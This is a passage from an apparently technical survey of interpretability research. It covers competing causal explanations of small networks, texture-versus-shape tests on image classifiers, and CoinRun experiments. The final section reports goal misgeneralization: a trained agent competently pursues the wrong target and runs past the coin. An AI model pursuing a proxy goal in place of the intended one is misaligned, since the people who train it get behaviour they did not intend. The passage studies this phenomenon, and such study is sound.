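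In another of their XOR networks, one neuron can have several readings. The thresholds they list imply that two first-layer neurons are most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one input is 1, and least active when both are 1. Such a neuron detects "not both" if the threshold lies between the two lower activity levels, and "neither" if it lies between the two upper ones. The network can compute XOR from one detector of each kind. One circuit in this network has 24 readings. In half of them, the first neuron detects "not both" and the second detects "neither", and in the other half the roles are reversed.

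These readings conflict only because each neuron has to be read as a gate with two values. "Each neuron's activation falls as the number of 1s rises" would describe both neurons without a threshold. Some of the other differences are just notation. For the same network, the researchers list "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)" as separate algorithms, although both use the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 swapped. The counts therefore overstate the disagreement, but some of it is real. In this network, for example, the variable "at least one" could be assigned to either of two neurons.

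Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of explanations rose steeply with layer size.

| Search | Median, two neurons per layer | Median, five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithms first | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one valid assignment in the algorithm search, and none had exactly one reading in the circuit search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the number stopped falling at about four gates.

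The circuit search is the weaker test, because it mainly checks whether a subnetwork gives the right outputs, and XOR has only four possible inputs. The algorithm search also checks the results of interventions. It left far fewer candidates, but usually still more than one. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can run such a search on a large language model, so we don't know how many explanations would pass there.

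### When the map does the work

In these searches, each variable had to correspond to a set of whole neurons. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, or even that the map be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the standard is almost empty. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
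- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer can be produced by some setting of the activations.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of the network. There is always an invertible map that makes the network match the algorithm perfectly, as long as interventions use only values that arise from real inputs.

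In the hierarchical equality task, for example, every input produces different activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can recover all four items from them. The map can then compute L itself and store the result in a separate coordinate. If a researcher changes that coordinate, the inverse map can produce activations that make the later layers give whatever answer the algorithm requires. The network then matches the algorithm perfectly, even if it never compared the first two items separately.

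Sutter and colleagues also tested what such maps can learn in practice. They trained a three-layer network on the equality task and tried to align it with both the algorithm that uses L and R and one that uses only L. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the network had combined the separate comparisons by then. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer.

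A third algorithm, which copies the first item and computes the answer from the copy, stayed at around 50 percent accuracy with every kind of map. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and the researchers' further experiments suggest that their non-linear map was too small to learn it.

The dilemma in the title is that a linear map may miss information the network stores non-linearly, while an unrestricted map can find almost anything. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the map should be allowed to be. Powerful probes raise the same problem.

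### Tests on untrained networks

Researchers can check for this problem by applying the same method to an untrained network with random parameters. On the equality task, Sutter and colleagues' most complex map reached over 80 percent interchange intervention accuracy on such a network.

They then tested Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the task from the GPT-2 experiments, in which a model has to name the person who receives something. Their algorithm for the task has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because it assumes that the network can solve the task.

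*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making such comparisons routine. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests.

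The paper compares probes on BERT with probes on 100 copies of BERT with random parameters. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. For part of speech, only probes on the middle layers of the trained model beat those on the random copies.

The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because much of it is already present in the vectors for individual words and survives a pass through random layers. The erasure experiments suggest that BERT relies on this information. The comparison shows only how much of a probe's success comes from what the trained layers have computed.

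A third experiment kept the trained word vectors of a Pythia model and randomised the layers above them. Probes explained about 45 percent of the variation in places' latitude and longitude from the word vectors alone, and about 38 percent after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network.

An untrained network that has a valid explanation may really compute the function being explained. Méloux and colleagues, for example, found several explanations for random networks that happened to compute a logic gate. The result for the small Pythia models is more worrying, because the map matched an algorithm to networks that could not do the task.

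### Linear maps, new inputs and simplicity

The most common response is to allow only linear maps. The theorem no longer applies under this restriction, and in the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps and the model's ability rose roughly together during training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn it into a formal argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

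Restricting the map to linear functions does not single out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues found many explanations even under the stricter rule of assigning variables to whole neurons. Linear maps include leaving the neurons as they are, so allowing them can only add explanations. Unless there is independent evidence that a network stores the variable linearly, the restriction is a convention. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that the linear assumption sometimes fails, such as a language model that represents the days of the week in a circle.

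Testing the map on new inputs can reveal that it depends on details of the inputs it was trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. The map had learned something about particular names, which an explanation of how the model handles names in general should not depend on. But this test can't separate explanations that work for every input, such as the 85 XOR circuits, which all give the right answer in all four cases.

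Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend simplicity as one of several virtues that make an explanation more likely to be true. They were responding to two research groups that had published inconsistent explanations of how the same model performed a task. However, they list three measures of simplicity (the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it) and note that these may rank explanations differently. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, choosing the smallest circuits still left more than one. If simplicity is a guide to truth, it can make some candidates more probable, but choosing between equally simple ones requires a convention.

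### More kinds of intervention

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which better experiments do restore uniqueness. It uses the OR circuit from before, which outputs 1 if A or B is 1, with a single input of 0 or 1 copied to both. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does one containing only B. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the correct circuit, which contains both, and provides no basis for choosing between the other two because they are mirror images.

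Setting one component to 1 while the input is 0 distinguishes between the explanations. If a circuit that leaves out a component is correct, changing that component will have no effect.

| Explanation | Predicted output with A set to 1, input 0 | Predicted output with B set to 1, input 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 |

The network outputs 1 in both cases, so only the last explanation fits. In general, if one of the candidates is exactly right, adding interventions can shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly but can't enlarge it. Méloux and colleagues scored interventions on one variable at a time, so changing several variables together might eliminate some of their 159 assignments. In a large network, though, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

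### Faithfulness to the steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that each network has a single ideal explanation in terms of its learned internal structure, and that other explanations are better or worse approximations to it. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, which depends on how close the activations it gives for each layer are to the network's own.

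This standard would eliminate some of the candidates. In the XOR network, interpreting a neuron as "not both" gives it two values, but the neuron has three levels. Describing it by the number of 1s matches the activations more closely, so that description is more faithful than either of the competing gates.

But the closest possible match is a complete copy of the network, which explains nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves want explanations to compress what they explain, and any compression leaves something out. Each input produces only one set of activations, so a description at that level of detail is unique. For shorter descriptions, researchers still have to decide which details matter, as they do when they choose how finely to describe an agent's goal.

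### Living with several explanations

The remaining reply is that having several explanations doesn't matter if they predict equally well. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations. The formulations refer to different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient.

Joshi and colleagues object that two explanations may match on every test researchers have run but differ on a new kind of input. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Success on a test supports a broader conclusion only if explanations that would fail elsewhere would also fail the test.

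If two explanations agree on every possible input and every possible intervention, the choice between them is a matter of convention, and researchers lose nothing by keeping both. Usually, though, researchers know only that the explanations agree on the tests run so far. Joshi and colleagues recommend specifying the whole set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well, and asking whether that set is small enough for the purpose. Finding the group of directions that carries a concept may be enough to steer a model towards it, but editing one piece of knowledge requires isolating individual variables.

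On this approach, the XOR networks support a definite conclusion about how the output depends on both inputs. Every valid explanation gives the same account of this dependence, because anyone can check it by changing the inputs. The explanations differ on the steps in between, so someone who wanted to change one of those steps would not yet know which neurons to edit.

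## Texture and shape in image classifiers

Unlike an XOR network, an image classifier has too many possible inputs to test them all, and shape and texture are not separate inputs that a researcher can set one at a time. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about which of the two image classifiers rely on, and successive tests have given different answers for the same type of network.

Most of the tests use convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. These networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The standard example is ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. Many researchers had assumed that such networks combine edges into parts, and parts into whole shapes.

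### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) report in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that BagNet-9, a version of ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, includes the right label among its top five predictions for 70 percent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 93 percent for the ordinary ResNet-50. Most ImageNet photographs evidently contain enough local detail to identify the object without its overall shape.

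The researchers first removed texture by using silhouettes and edge drawings, and convolutional networks recognised far fewer of these than people did. But the networks had never seen such pictures in training, so they might have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore made images that looked more like photographs but combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

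The test images combined shapes and textures from 16 everyday categories, such as cat, bottle and truck. The source pictures were 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, all of which the four tested networks classified correctly. An animal's texture was a patch of its skin or fur, and a man-made object's texture was usually a crowd of similar objects, such as many bottles side by side. Style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, produced five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 images in total. Shape and texture came from the same category in 80 of these images and from different categories in the other 1,200.

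Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers grouped the networks' ImageNet labels into the same 16 categories. They summarised the results as a ratio, now usually called shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match an image's shape, among those that match either its shape or its texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9 percent, compared with 42.9 percent for AlexNet, 31.2 percent for GoogLeNet, 22.1 percent for ResNet-50 and 17.2 percent for VGG-16. All four networks therefore followed texture more often than shape. For example, ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant. The networks' preference for texture was weaker when the conflicting images were silhouettes filled with textures.

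To test whether the training data were responsible, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserves an object's outline but makes its texture useless as a cue. BagNet-9's score fell from 70 to 10 percent when it was trained and tested on these pictures, so small patches were no longer enough to classify most of them. ResNet-50 still reached 79 percent, and its shape bias on the conflict images rose from 22 to 81 percent. The same architecture can therefore learn to rely on shape if the training pictures make texture useless.

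### How training changes the winner

Textures might still be easier than shapes for convolutional networks to learn. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested this in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) by training networks directly on images whose shape and texture conflicted, with one or the other as the right answer. In their cleanest comparison, the images were large letters built out of small copies of another letter, so the two cues differed only in size. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. The preference for texture must therefore come mainly from training on ImageNet.

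One cause was the random cropping routinely used in that training to add variety. Some crops cover as little as 8 percent of a photograph's area, and a small crop can lose most of an animal's outline but still show plenty of fur. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 percent. Distorting the colours, blurring the photographs and adding noise also raised it, presumably because these changes make surface detail less reliable. The architecture mattered much less. Replacing the convolutions with attention gave a shape bias of 20.2 percent, compared with 23.2 percent for a matching convolutional network.

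The table shows how ResNet-50 answered the conflict images as the researchers added one change after another to its training.

| Training | Named the shape | Named the texture | Named neither | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion added | 15.3% | 44.2% | 40.5% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur and noise added | 20.1% | 35.5% | 44.4% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
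| Crops of at least 64% of the area | 29.1% | 30.7% | 40.2% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Stronger changes and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 38.4% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The last network classifies by shape more often than by texture, but it is less accurate on ordinary photographs. All five networks gave labels that matched neither the shape nor the texture in roughly 40 percent of the images, which the shape bias doesn't measure.

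Even a network that usually classifies images by texture contains information about their shape. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of a ResNet-50 near its output. The probes identified the shape in 66.2 percent of conflict images (chance is 6.25 percent), but the network itself classified only 16.3 percent of the images by shape. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, probes identified shape more accurately than texture (77.9 against 65.6 percent), yet AlexNet classified images by texture more often than by shape.

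The probes had an advantage over the networks' own output layers, because they had learned to ignore texture from conflict images, while the output layers had learned from ordinary photographs, where shape and texture agree. Probes on later layers also identified shape less accurately, so some of the shape information was lost on the way to the output.

Shape may still have contributed to the networks' answers, as the coin contributes to the two-cue policy's score. An image classifier could add up evidence from shape and texture and answer "elephant" whenever the texture evidence is stronger.

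### Faults in the conflict images

A conflict test compares two cues fairly only if each is clear and free of the other. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argue that the stylised images meet neither condition.

Texture and shape cues are not fully separated in conflict images. Burgert and colleagues note that the transferred textures also contain colour and pieces of outline. For example, a network that labels a texture made from a picture of many bottles as "bottle" may be recognising small bottle shapes. Kim and colleagues compared networks' accuracy on each category across several tests. Accuracy on the shapes in conflict images correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so the images seem to convey local contours better than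 overall form. Accuracy on the textures also correlated with accuracy on these tests of shape.

The texture and shape cues also differ in strength. Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Burgert and colleagues argue that this favours texture in a network that adds up local evidence from every position. Kim and colleagues describe an image where a keyboard is covered in elephant texture and can't be recognised.

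People often find the textures harder to identify than the shapes. When Kim and colleagues asked participants to name both cues in the stylised images, they got 78 percent of the shapes right but only 42 percent of the textures. In one version of their experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore the shape and report the texture. Hermann and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found that only 14.2 percent were correct. People's shape bias of 95.9 percent may therefore partly reflect their difficulty in identifying the textures. The answer icons, which showed the outlines of objects, may also have increased the bias.

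The networks did not have this difficulty. Geirhos and colleagues had selected texture pictures that the networks classified correctly, and Hermann and colleagues point out that style transfer relies on features from a network trained on ImageNet. The gap between people and networks is therefore partly a difference in what each could make out in the images.

Kim and colleagues also criticise the ratio. A network whose output matches the shape in 8 percent of images and the texture in 2 percent has a shape bias of 80 percent, and so does a network whose output matches the shape in 80 percent and the texture in 20 percent. The ratio can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures, even if it has not improved at recognising shapes.

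Their last objection is that the usual scoring considers only 16 categories. If a network's best guess is "rabbit", which is not one of them, the scoring ignores that guess and may record "cat" instead. When Kim and colleagues counted only the top guess among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, convolutional networks named the shape in an average of 4 percent of the conflict images and the texture in 21 percent. The choice of labels therefore matters for claims about how well networks recognise either cue, but it makes little difference to ResNet-50's shape bias, which is 22 percent with the restricted labels and just under 20 percent with all of them.

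### One cue at a time

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, in which each image contains only one cue. It has ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglass and iPod, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberry and cheetah, with 300 images in each. A shape image shows an object's contours in white on black. A texture image consists of rearranged patches from inside the object, so no outline remains. People identified 99 percent of the shapes and 87 percent of the textures.

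The scoring uses all 1,000 labels and gives partial credit. An image scores 1 if the network ranks the right label first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. The average score over the shape images measures the network's sensitivity to shape, and the average over the texture images measures its sensitivity to texture.

ResNet-50 scored 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, so the strong preference for texture disappeared. BagNet-9, which sees only tiny patches, scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, as expected. Among other convolutional networks, VGG-16 scored higher for texture (0.67) than for shape (0.55), while ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, scored higher for shape (0.66) than for texture (0.53).

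The near tie for ResNet-50 depends on the choice of categories, because the two scores come from different objects. Categories with more distinctive shapes or textures could have put either score ahead. The test also measures how well a network classifies with one cue at a time and never puts the two in conflict, so the two-cue policy would get a perfect score on both.

To validate the REFINED-BIAS benchmark, Kim and colleagues compared five groups of training methods. They expected four groups to increase the preference for shape and the fifth, adversarial training, to have no effect. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist tiny changes to an image that would otherwise mislead it. REFINED-BIAS gave the expected result for all five groups, while the stylised images gave it for only one.

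This is good evidence only if the expectations were right. On the stylised images, the strongest version of one kind of adversarial training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 74 percent. On REFINED-BIAS, the same network scored 0.43 for shape and 0.50 for texture, both lower than the ordinary network's scores. Kim and colleagues conclude that the older test is misleading. But both results could be correct, since training might change which cue the network follows when the two conflict without helping it recognise either cue alone.

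### Removing texture or shape

Burgert and colleagues tested how much networks need each cue in ordinary photographs. Their suppression test weakens one cue and measures the loss of accuracy. They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and altered each one in four ways.

- To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely preserves strong edges.
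- To suppress global shape, they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To suppress local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
- To suppress colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table shows how much accuracy people and networks kept, as a percentage of their accuracy on the original photographs. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions.

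| | Without texture | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 89.2% | 87.0% | 24.0% | 98.7% |
| CLIP | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy without texture and 83 percent without global shape, but only 28 percent without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. In a further test, suppressing local shape reduced accuracy more than suppressing texture did in 88 percent of the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

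Shuffling removes shape, but it also creates false edges where the pieces meet, an example of what Li and Janson call spoofing. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by copying only the borders of the shuffled pieces onto the original photograph. With an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54 percent of its accuracy when only the borders were added and 7 percent with the full shuffle. The borders therefore explain a good part of the loss but not all of it, and they also interrupt some real contours.

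The dispute is partly about what counts as texture and what counts as shape. Geirhos and colleagues count any region with the same statistics throughout as texture, so a group of many bottles side by side is a texture. Burgert and colleagues count contours at the level of an object's parts as local shape, and suggest that the networks may have relied on these contours in the conflict test. Both descriptions fit a network that responds to patterns a few dozen pixels wide and depends little on their overall arrangement. BagNet-9 classifies many images correctly using even smaller patterns.

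### Which cue wins and what is lost

The results of the conflict and suppression tests would be compatible even if everyone agreed on the definitions. A conflict test shows which cue decides the answer when the two disagree, while a suppression test shows how much accuracy a network loses when one cue is weakened and the others remain. A network could follow texture on stylised images and still classify most photographs correctly after a filter has removed much of their texture, just as the two-cue policy follows the wall but can work without it.

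Conversely, a network may lose a lot of accuracy without a cue that it seldom follows when cues conflict, because many photographs contain no good substitute for that cue. Conflict tests on agents have the same limitation. If a maze-solving agent chooses colour over shape, for example, that does not show how well it would do without colour.

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) call what conflict tests measure "cue preference" and reserve "reliance" for what suppression tests measure. Under the counterfactual definition, both are kinds of reliance. Stylising an image changes a cue to a different value, while filtering removes some of the cue. This difference resembles the one between random-value and average-value removal.

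### Equal amounts of damage

Jiang and colleagues raised a different problem with the suppression test. A network's loss of accuracy depends both on how much it relies on the suppressed cue and on how much useful information the alteration destroys. A strong shuffle may therefore reduce accuracy more than a weak filter, whichever cue the classifier relies on.

Burgert and colleagues' measurements suggest that their alterations were unequal in strength. At a setting close to the one used in the main test, the bilateral filter left about half of the original texture, according to two measures of fine detail. The 6 by 6 shuffle left 18 percent of the original shape, according to two measures of edges. These percentages are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Jiang and colleagues show that such measures can be misleading. When they move a photograph five pixels sideways,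 the shape measures fall sharply, although the object is as easy to recognise as before.

They therefore proposed a common scale, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates in four steps how much an alteration blurs the distinctions between categories.

1. Describe each image by a long list of numbers that record how strongly it varies at different scales and orientations. The calculation uses wavelets, a standard tool in image processing, and covers 21 regions: the whole image, its quarters and its sixteenths.
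2. Using only the unaltered images, compress these lists to at most 512 numbers each, then find the combinations (at most 15) that best separate the 16 categories.
3. Apply the same combinations to the altered images, and divide the spread between categories by the spread within them.
4. Compare this ratio with its value for the unaltered images.

If **z**ᵢ is the description of image i after the second step, **μ**ₖ the average for category k, nₖ the number of images in that category and **μ** the average for all images, the ratio is

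J = Σₖ nₖ‖**μ**ₖ − **μ**‖² / Σₖ Σᵢ ‖**z**ᵢ − **μ**ₖ‖²

where the inner sum in the denominator runs over the images in category k. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The index is then

SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(unaltered)

An SDI of 0 means the categories are as well separated after an alteration as before it. If an alteration reduced J from 2 to 1.5, its SDI would be 0.25.

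Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with a Gaussian blur, which softens everything in the image, and shape with a grid distortion, which bends the image. They varied the strength of both and compared how much accuracy networks kept at similar SDI values. All five convolutional networks they tested kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. On this evidence, the networks depend more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

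However, the matching does not explain all of the reversal. Before introducing it, Jiang and colleagues tested the networks at one fixed setting of each alteration, with these results:

| Network | Accuracy kept under blur | Accuracy kept under distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 72.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% |

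Four of the five networks lost more accuracy under blur even before the researchers matched the damage. Matching reversed the result only for EfficientNet, so much of the disagreement with the 2025 study probably comes from the new alterations.

Jiang and colleagues had good reasons to replace shuffling, which mixes the object with its background and creates false edges. But a distorted object still has a continuous outline, so distortion and shuffling remove different aspects of shape. Blurring also differs from the bilateral filter that Burgert and colleagues used in their main test. One measure of shape, which compares the direction and strength of edges, fell to 57 percent of its original value under blur, but only to 86 percent under the bilateral filter in the 2025 measurements. Some of the accuracy that networks lose under blur may therefore be due to weaker outlines. Testing the objection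 on its own would require keeping the original filter and shuffling, and matching only their strength.

### Whether a common scale can be neutral

Any scale for comparing blur with distortion determines how much blur counts as equal to a given amount of distortion, and that choice can decide the result. Suppose a network loses as much accuracy under mild blur as under mild distortion, and as much under strong blur as under strong distortion. The table below uses invented numbers to show the damage on two possible scales.

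| Alteration | Accuracy kept | Damage on scale A | Damage on scale B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild blur | 90% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Strong blur | 60% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Mild distortion | 90% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Strong distortion | 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A researcher who sets both blur and distortion to 0.4 on scale A compares strong blur with mild distortion, and concludes that the network relies on texture. On scale B, the same value gives mild blur and strong distortion, and the same network seems to rely on shape.

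The SDI takes its exchange rate from a simple classifier based on handcrafted wavelet features. Jiang and colleagues' finding is therefore relative to that classifier: compared with it, convolutional networks suffer more from blur than from distortion. The wavelet features might be especially sensitive to distortion, because most of them describe a fixed region of the image and distortion can move part of an object into another region. If they are, the index will behave like scale A.

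The way the index is fitted adds to the uncertainty, because the combinations that separate the categories come from the same 800 images that supply the unaltered value of J. With up to 512 numbers per image, the procedure could find some separation even if the category labels were random. An alteration might then lower J by disturbing these accidental patterns, without making any object harder to recognise. Jiang and colleagues report broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, so the exact formula for J matters less, but those measures don't show what would happen with different image features. The researchers limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks, images and reference features they used.

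Human accuracy could provide another scale for how harsh each manipulation is. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, people lost about 2 percent of their accuracy when a filter removed texture, 4 percent when a global shuffle removed global shape and 24 percent when a local shuffle removed local shape. By that standard, the local shuffle was much harsher than the other two, which were roughly comparable. The basic ResNet-50 lost 20 percent without texture and 17 percent without global shape, so by the same standard it depended slightly more on texture than on global shape. But people made so few errors in those two conditions that the match between them is imprecise. The scale also reflects people's own reliance on shape.

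One could measure the damage to an image by how much information about its category remains for an ideal classifier. This measure is neutral in the sense that it doesn't depend on any particular observer's habits, but it gives strange results for shuffling. The shuffled pieces still contain every pixel, and an ideal classifier could often reassemble them like a jigsaw puzzle, so even a severe shuffle would count as nearly harmless. Matching on this scale would pair severe shuffles with very slight blurs, and almost any network would appear to rely on shape.

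It seems unlikely that both sides would accept any scale as neutral between the two cues, but comparing two networks on the same shuffled photographs doesn't require one. Under the 6 by 6 shuffle, ResNet-50 kept 28 percent of its accuracy with basic training and 62 percent with modern training, so the change in training made the same architecture much less vulnerable to that alteration. Burgert and colleagues point out that some modern training methods alter images in ways that resemble their suppression tests, so the network may have done better because it had trained on similarly damaged pictures, rather than because it used shape differently.

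They also compared ResNet-50s trained on different kinds of images. Suppressing texture hurt performance much more in networks trained on satellite and aerial images than in those trained on everyday photographs, and suppressing colour hurt performance most in networks trained on medical images. These differences make sense because fields and residential areas have few distinctive outlines and some medical diagnoses depend on colour. The comparisons show that a network's reliance on texture and on shape depends on which cues were useful in training, but they can't establish whether a single network relies more on one than the other.

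## The CoinRun agent and the coin, the wall or the direction right

In a video game, a programmer can move one object and keep everything else in place, whereas it is hard to change an object's shape in a photograph without changing its texture. Researchers have used CoinRun, the game behind the two-cue corridor, in this way several times. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game to test how well agents cope with levels they have not seen before. A character starts at the far left of each level, and the only coin is at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. The level ends when the character dies by hitting an obstacle, collects the coin or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. Only the coin gives a reward. A program generates the levels at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes.

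In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is the standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent acts competently in a new setting but appears to pursue a goal other than the one rewarded in training.

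At least three cues would have produced the correct actions in training: the coin, the end wall and the direction right. Moving the coin separates it from the other two cues, but following the wall and going right still lead to the same actions.

### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it on many levels, because the coin often lies in its path. To find out how often, Langosco and colleagues calculated how many coins an agent would collect if the coins were invisible but still counted when touched. If an agent collects a share p of visible coins and a share q of invisible ones, p − q measures the effect of seeing the coin. The agent and the levels are the same in both cases, so this is close to an ideal test of reliance.

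Two teams got different results with this baseline. Langosco's agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level less often than the baseline predicted, even when the coin had never moved in training, which suggests that the coin had some influence. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agents earned nearly the same average reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that they collected coins only by accident.

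The two teams also measured different things. Langosco and colleagues counted the levels on which the agent missed the coin and reached the end. A visible coin could lower that number by making the agent die or get stuck more often, without helping it collect more coins.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used another baseline in their *CoinRun* replication. Their trained agent collected the coin on 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. A program that always moved right, switching at random between running, jumping and moving down, collected it on 55.50 percent. The sampling error in the agent's score is about 0.2 percentage points, so the 3.63-point gap is probably not due to chance.

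But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coin. The simple program can't see the coin, enemies or lava, so it may die before it reaches coins further along the level. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's better survival could explain the whole gap. An agent that has learned to jump over obstacles may also jump over coins and miss some of them. The effect of seeing the coin could therefore be smaller or larger than 3.63 points.

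The agent's behaviour on individual levels is more informative. On one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it. Armstrong and colleagues retrained an agent with a proprietary method they were promoting, and the retrained agent turned back for the coin in the same situation. It collected 71.70 percent of the coins overall, so an agent that looked for the coin could do much better than 59 percent.

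CoinRun scores should be compared with random play even when the coin has not been moved. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, found that random play on new CoinRun levels earned an average reward of 3.28 out of 10, which means it reached the coin on about a third of the levels. Agents trained for 8 million steps averaged 5.72 when they sampled actions from the network's probabilities, but the same networks averaged 3.57, statistically indistinguishable from random play, when they always took the most probable action. Keshari's agents had much less training than Langosco's, but the result shows that a test of an agent should specify how the agent chooses its actions.

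Deciding what counts as failure also requires a baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward on the test but doesn't specify how low. The reward an agent earns when the coin is invisible would be a natural baseline, because an agent that does no better with a visible coin gains nothing from seeing it.

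### Moving the coin in a few training levels

How often the agent misses the coin depends on how consistently the coin appears at the end of the level in training. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 percent of the 100,000 training levels, the agents missed it much less often in the test. Moving the coin in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of each level also learned to collect coins elsewhere.

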